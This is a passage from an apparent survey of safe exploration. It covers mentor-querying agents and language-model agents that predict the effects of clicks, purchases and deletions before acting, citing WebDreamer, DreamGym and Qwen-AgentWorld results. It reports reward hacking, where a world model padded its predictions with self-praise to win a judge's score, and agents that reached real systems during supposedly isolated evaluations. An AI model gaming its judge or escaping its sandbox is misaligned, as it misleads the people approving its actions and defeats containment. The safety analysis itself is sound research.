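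The researchers tested an approximate version in a 10 × 10 grid where about a fifth of the cells were traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7 per cent of steps.

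Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not make Mentee safe. Mentee could generalise badly and enter a trap while pursuing reward. It would still satisfy the formula there, because the formula compares Mentee with the mentor from Mentee's *current* position, and the mentor could do no better from inside the trap.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* closes this loophole by comparing the total reward the agent and the mentor earn when they start in the same place and then act separately. If the agent falls into the pit and the mentor walks around it, the gap between their totals keeps growing. The paper proves that the average gap per step still goes to zero, as does the rate at which the agent asks for help.

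The agent decides when to ask by measuring similarity. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action, and the agent looks for an earlier situation in which the mentor chose that action. If the closest one is more than a set distance away, the agent asks. This relies on the assumption that advice carries over between similar situations, which the paper calls *local generalisation*:

$$\left|\mu(s, \pi^m(s)) - \mu(s, \pi^m(s'))\right| \le L \lVert s - s' \rVert.$$

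Here $\mu(s,a)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe after action $a$ in situation $s$, $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, and $L$ limits how quickly the safety of copied advice can change.

This becomes difficult in the porcelain cup example. If the mentor grips a 350-gram cup with 6 newtons per finger, the same grip drops a 370-gram cup, which needs 6.05 newtons. According to the paper, a better description of the situation would make the two cups less similar, for instance by recording how close each is to slipping. The agent doesn't need the full description, but it needs a reliable measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, and obtaining one is, by the paper's own account, far from trivial.

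The number of questions can also be very large. If $n$ numbers describe each situation, the proven limit on the share of $T$ steps at which the agent asks shrinks in proportion to

$$T^{-1/(2n+2)}.$$

With two numbers, such as a position on a floor, reducing this limit to a tenth takes a million times as many steps. With ten numbers, which is few for a robot arm and the objects around it, it takes $10^{22}$ times as many. These are worst-case guarantees, and a real robot might need far fewer questions. They show that an agent can become self-sufficient in principle, but they don't guarantee that it would do so within a machine's lifetime.

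A robot or vehicle that asks for help also needs a safe way to wait for the answer. A robot arm holding a cup can usually stay still while a person decides what the arm should do, but a helicopter halfway through a roll cannot stop and wait.

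## Software agents that predict an action's effects before taking it

The agents in this section are language models that browse the web, write code or use other programs as tools. Their states are web pages, files and the text that tools return, and their actions are clicks, commands and messages. A shopping page stays the same while an agent decides what to do, so the agent has time to predict the result of each click before making it. Most actions are easy to undo, but paying for something, deleting a file or sending a message may not be.

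A language model can also serve as the dynamics model. Given a description of the current page and a proposed action, it predicts in text what will appear next. It can often do this without recordings from that site because it was trained on a great deal of text about websites and computers.

### Three clicks on a shopping page

Suppose a user asks an agent to put a disk costing less than £60 in the basket and leave the payment to the user. The agent has found a suitable disk for £55 and considers three clicks. The dynamics model predicts the result of each click, and a second call to a language model scores the predicted result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0).

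| Click | Predicted result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Details" | a page with the disk's specifications | 0.5 |
| "Add to basket" | the basket contains one disk for £55 | 1 |
| "Buy now" | the shop charges the saved card and confirms the order | 0 |

The agent clicks "Add to basket", and the order exists only in a prediction.

The scale has no separate value for harm, so an unwanted purchase scores the same as a useless click. Suppose the user wants to see the checkout page, and "Buy now" leads there in four of five predictions but places the order in the fifth. Its average score is 0.8, which beats a safe click that scores 0.5, so the agent accepts a predicted 20 per cent chance of an unwanted order. A stricter rule would reject any click if even one prediction shows a purchase. But if the true chance of a purchase is 20 per cent and each prediction shows one with that probability, there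 is about a one-in-three chance that none of the five predictions will show a purchase ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$).

### The first web agents that planned this way

The scoring scale comes from WebDreamer. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents WebDreamer as a form of model-predictive control for the web. A language model proposes several actions, discards the irrelevant ones, describes how each remaining action would change the page, and scores the predicted results. The agent then carries out the highest-scoring action.

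Earlier agents searched by trying actions on the site itself and going back when an action failed. Gu and colleagues point out that an agent can't go back after it has submitted an order. They could compare this approach with WebDreamer's only on VisualWebArena, a set of test websites that researchers can reset. WebDreamer completed 23.6 per cent of the tasks there, compared with 26.2 per cent for the agent that tried actions out and 17.6 per cent for one that only reacted to the current page. On 100 tasks on real websites, WebDreamer completed 37 per cent and the reactive agent completed 26 per cent.

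The predictions themselves seem to have helped, because asking the language model to rank the actions without predicting their results brought only a small improvement. However, these figures measure completed tasks, not how often either agent bought, deleted or sent something it should not have.

A year earlier, ToolEmu (2023) used a language model to imitate an agent's tools. Developers could find risky behaviour, such as misuse of an email program, without connecting the agent to the real program. Developers use ToolEmu to find faults before release, whereas WebDreamer makes predictions while the agent is working.

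Like ReQueST, both approaches generate hypothetical behaviour, but in WebDreamer a language model, rather than a person, scores it. Nobody has therefore taught the agent what this particular user would consider unsafe.

### How accurate the predictions are

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as dynamics models in five text environments. It compared general models, which saw at most three examples, with small models trained on tens of thousands of recordings from each environment, including failed attempts. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real response exactly.

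The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three examples and for a trained model with 7 billion parameters. The last column covers longer predictions by the trained model. Agents chose whole sequences of actions inside the trained model, and the researchers then replayed them in the real environment. The *consistency ratio* is the success rate of the replayed actions divided by the agents' success rate when acting in the real environment from the start.

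| Environment | Claude, exact matches | Trained model, exact matches | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| Science experiments (SciWorld) | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| Text adventures (TextWorld) | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| Online shop (WebShop) | 56.7% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| Calls to software tools (StableToolBench) | 0% | 48.9% | not tested |

The trained model was nearly perfect in the two environments with the most regular rules and much weaker in the shop, where 79 per cent of its single-step predictions were correct. If errors were independent, only 31 per cent of five-step predictions would match the real shop at every step. Exact matching is a harsh standard because it counts different wording as an error even when the meaning is the same, but the low consistency ratio for the shop shows that many of the errors mattered.

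The main difficulty was predicting search results. When Li and colleagues started the predictions from real search results, the ratio for one agent, GPT-4o, rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. Searching a shop changes very little, so an agent can safely run real searches and reserve prediction for the purchase.

The model's accuracy also depended on which agent was acting. It was trained on recordings of GPT-4o and was less reliable for weaker agents, which did things that GPT-4o would not have done. In one comparison on the science experiments, replacing GPT-4o's recordings with an equal number from four different agents raised the ratio for the weaker GPT-4o-mini from 0.49 to 0.81. As with the robots, a model trained only on recordings of competent behaviour is poor at predicting the effects of mistakes.

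*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by the Qwen Team, reports a larger test in environments closer to everyday computer use. It describes language models trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions with search engines, command lines, code, software tools, websites, phones and desktop computers. In one example, an agent taps "Buy Now" in a phone app and the model predicts the checkout screen. The team tested its own models and other developers' models, comparing 2,170 predictions from each with what actually happened. Another language model scored the predictions on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality.

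The team's largest model had the best average, 58.7 out of 100, barely ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. Search was again the hardest area, with a best score of 37.8, while the best scores for code and tools were about 70. Factual accuracy was the weakest of the five qualities. These are the developer's own results, and every model fell far short of a perfect score, which matters more than the small lead over GPT-5.4.

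The training also led to reward hacking. The reward came mostly from a language model that judged the predictions, and the trained model learned to raise its score by adding self-praise, such as a remark that the operation had completed successfully, without making its predictions more accurate. This is worrying in a safety check because a person who read such a prediction before approving a deletion would be falsely reassured. The team countered the reward hacking by having a program check some predictions and by requiring exact matches where only one answer was possible.

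### Checking a purchase before making it

Li and colleagues also used their model to check an irreversible action before the agent took it. In WebShop, an episode ends when the agent checks out, so the agent cannot correct a wrong purchase. Before each checkout, the model predicted the outcome, and the agent bought the item only if the model predicted success. Otherwise the agent kept shopping, up to a maximum number of checks.

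With up to four checks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 61 to 65 per cent, and GPT-4o's from 29 to 34 per cent. Allowing more checks did not always help: GPT-4-turbo's rate rose from 18 to 33 per cent with up to two checks, but only to 26 per cent with up to 50. Li and colleagues explain that repeated checks change the text the agent reads, and therefore its behaviour, in ways that make the predictions less reliable.

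Simple probability may also contribute. Suppose the model wrongly approves 30 per cent of bad purchases, independently each time. If the agent proposes ten bad purchases in a row, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97.$$

If an agent keeps proposing actions until one passes the check, each attempt makes it more likely to find an action that the check wrongly approves, much as a planner can find plans that look good only because of errors in its model. It would be safer for the agent to stop and ask the user after two or three rejections.

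The experiment shows that predicting a single critical step can help, even with an imperfect model. It is weaker evidence about harm because the results do not separate wrong purchases from unfinished tasks.

### Practising on predicted experience

Developers can also use predictions to train an agent before it acts. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamGym, in which a language model simulates the environment. The model predicts a simplified page, such as a list of products and buttons instead of the page's code, and determines at the end whether the agent has completed the task. To keep its predictions consistent, it uses the history of the episode and similar earlier experiences. It also generates variations on tasks that the agent completes only some of the time, because the agent learns most from these.

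The table gives success rates for an agent with 8 billion parameters. The same reinforcement learning algorithm trained it in all three cases.

| Training | Real steps | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena (test websites) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment only | 80,000 | 65.0% | 70.9% | 6.1% |
| Predicted experience only | 0 | 63.9% | 66.3% | 9.1% |
| Predicted, then real | 5,000 | 75.0% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

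Training on predicted experience worked almost as well as training on 80,000 real steps in the shop, somewhat less well for household tasks and better on the test websites, where success remained rare. The method still needed real data, because the model that simulated the environment had learned from recordings, but it needed fewer of them. After learning from 10,000 recorded steps, the model could train a shopping agent to a success rate above 50 per cent.

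Chen and colleagues argue that training requires only varied and informative experience in which actions have sensible consequences, not a perfectly realistic environment. Their results support this for learning skills, but learning to act safely may require more realism in a few places. For example, if the model always predicts that a deleted file is still in the recycle bin, the agent will learn that deletion is harmless.

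Developers can also instruct such a model to simulate failures. The Qwen Team had its model return tool errors and incomplete results, which are rare in ordinary use. On 127 tasks that require several tools, training in an ordinary simulation raised an agent's success rate from 21.5 to 24.6 per cent, and training with these simulated failures raised it to 33.8 per cent. In another experiment, a search agent practised in invented worlds, where its searches returned made-up facts. It scored 50.3 on a test of collecting information from the real web, compared with 45.6 for an agent trained with a live search engine. Similar instructions could simulate situations just before an accident, such as a payment form that already contains the user's card details, although the team did not test this.

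### Alternatives that the agent really carries out

A related method, described in *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), generates its experience by acting. It starts from recordings of experts. At each recorded state, the agent proposes several alternatives to the expert's action, and the researchers carry them out and record what happens. For example, an agent booking a flight may enter an invalid date and see the error message.

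The agent learns from these results in one of two ways, neither of which requires a reward. It can first learn to predict the next state after each action and then learn to imitate the expert. Or it can write an explanation of why the expert's action led to a better result than the alternative, and learn from that explanation.

Both methods improved on plain imitation in all eight environments and for all three models tested. In WebShop, learning to predict raised the smallest model's success rate from 41.8 to 60.2 per cent. When an 8-billion-parameter agent learned from explanations written without the real outcomes, its success rate in WebShop fell from 47.3 to 25.0 per cent.

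For safe exploration, however, this method differs from WebDreamer and DreamGym because the agent actually carries out the alternative actions. With $N$ expert states and $K$ alternatives at each, it takes $N \times K$ actions that the expert did not choose. With 1,000 states and four alternatives, that is 4,000 actions, any of which might place an order. Such orders are harmless in a copy of a shop that developers can reset, but a real shop would process them.

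Collecting data for a dynamics model can raise the same problem. Gu and colleagues trained a small version of their predictor on 3.1 million interactions, which a program produced by clicking, typing and selecting options roughly at random on web pages. They filtered out potentially harmful data afterwards, but as with the falls in the 3D arena, this did not undo the actions. A random click on a public page is unlikely to do much damage, but the same program would be dangerous in a browser logged in to someone's email or bank.

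A test environment protects the outside world only if it is separate from it. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, and OpenAI in August 2026, that their agents had reached real systems during evaluations, so a training environment that developers believe is isolated may not be.

### What the predictor cannot see

Much of what determines an action's effect does not appear on the web page. Clicking "Buy now" may place an order immediately for customers with a saved card and open a form for everyone else. The agent would have to check the account settings to find out which will happen.

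*Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out that a realistic environment's state may not fit into a single prompt, so a fixed summary can leave out information the prediction depends on. For example, the effect of deleting a folder depends on whether any of thousands of other files refer to it. The agent could search for such references before deleting the folder, since reading files changes nothing.

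Accuracy tests can miss this weakness. The Qwen Team's judge accepts any plausible content for a file that existed before the interaction began, because the model has no access to the real content. That is a fair way to compare models, but a user about to delete the file needs to know its real content.

Other people are even harder to predict. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes a model that considers several replies a user might give, then predicts one likely reply. If 19 out of 20 customers would accept an automatic refund and one would lose money because of it, the likely reply does not reveal that loss.

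Predicting only the next page can miss the harm. After an agent sends an embarrassing email to the user's boss, the next page shows that the message was sent, as it would after a harmless one. The agent has to judge the message's content or predict further ahead, and longer predictions are less reliable. WebDreamer worked best when it looked only one step ahead. With two or three steps, the language model began to simulate clicks on things that were not on the predicted page, and the plans started to look equally promising.

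Predictions also take time. WebDreamer needed about three to four minutes per task on the test websites, compared with a little over one minute for the reactive agent. Trying actions out and going back took longer still, at 12 to 16 minutes, but a user may find even WebDreamer slow. Checking only irreversible actions, as in the WebShop experiment, saves most of this time. However, the agent then has to know which actions are irreversible, and it will not check an action that it wrongly considers harmless.

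The predictor may also make the same mistakes as the agent. In the main version of WebDreamer, the same language model proposes the actions, predicts their results and scores them. If it mistakes a monthly subscription for a single purchase when it proposes the click, it will probably repeat the error when it predicts the result. Wang and colleagues warn of such *common-mode failures*, in which components that share data or internal representations fail together.

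A predictor from another developer might make different mistakes, but language models learn from much of the same text, so developers would have to measure how often the two models fail together. For payments, a simple program that requires the user's approval is safer because it doesn't depend on a prediction, but a simple program can't recognize every embarrassing email.
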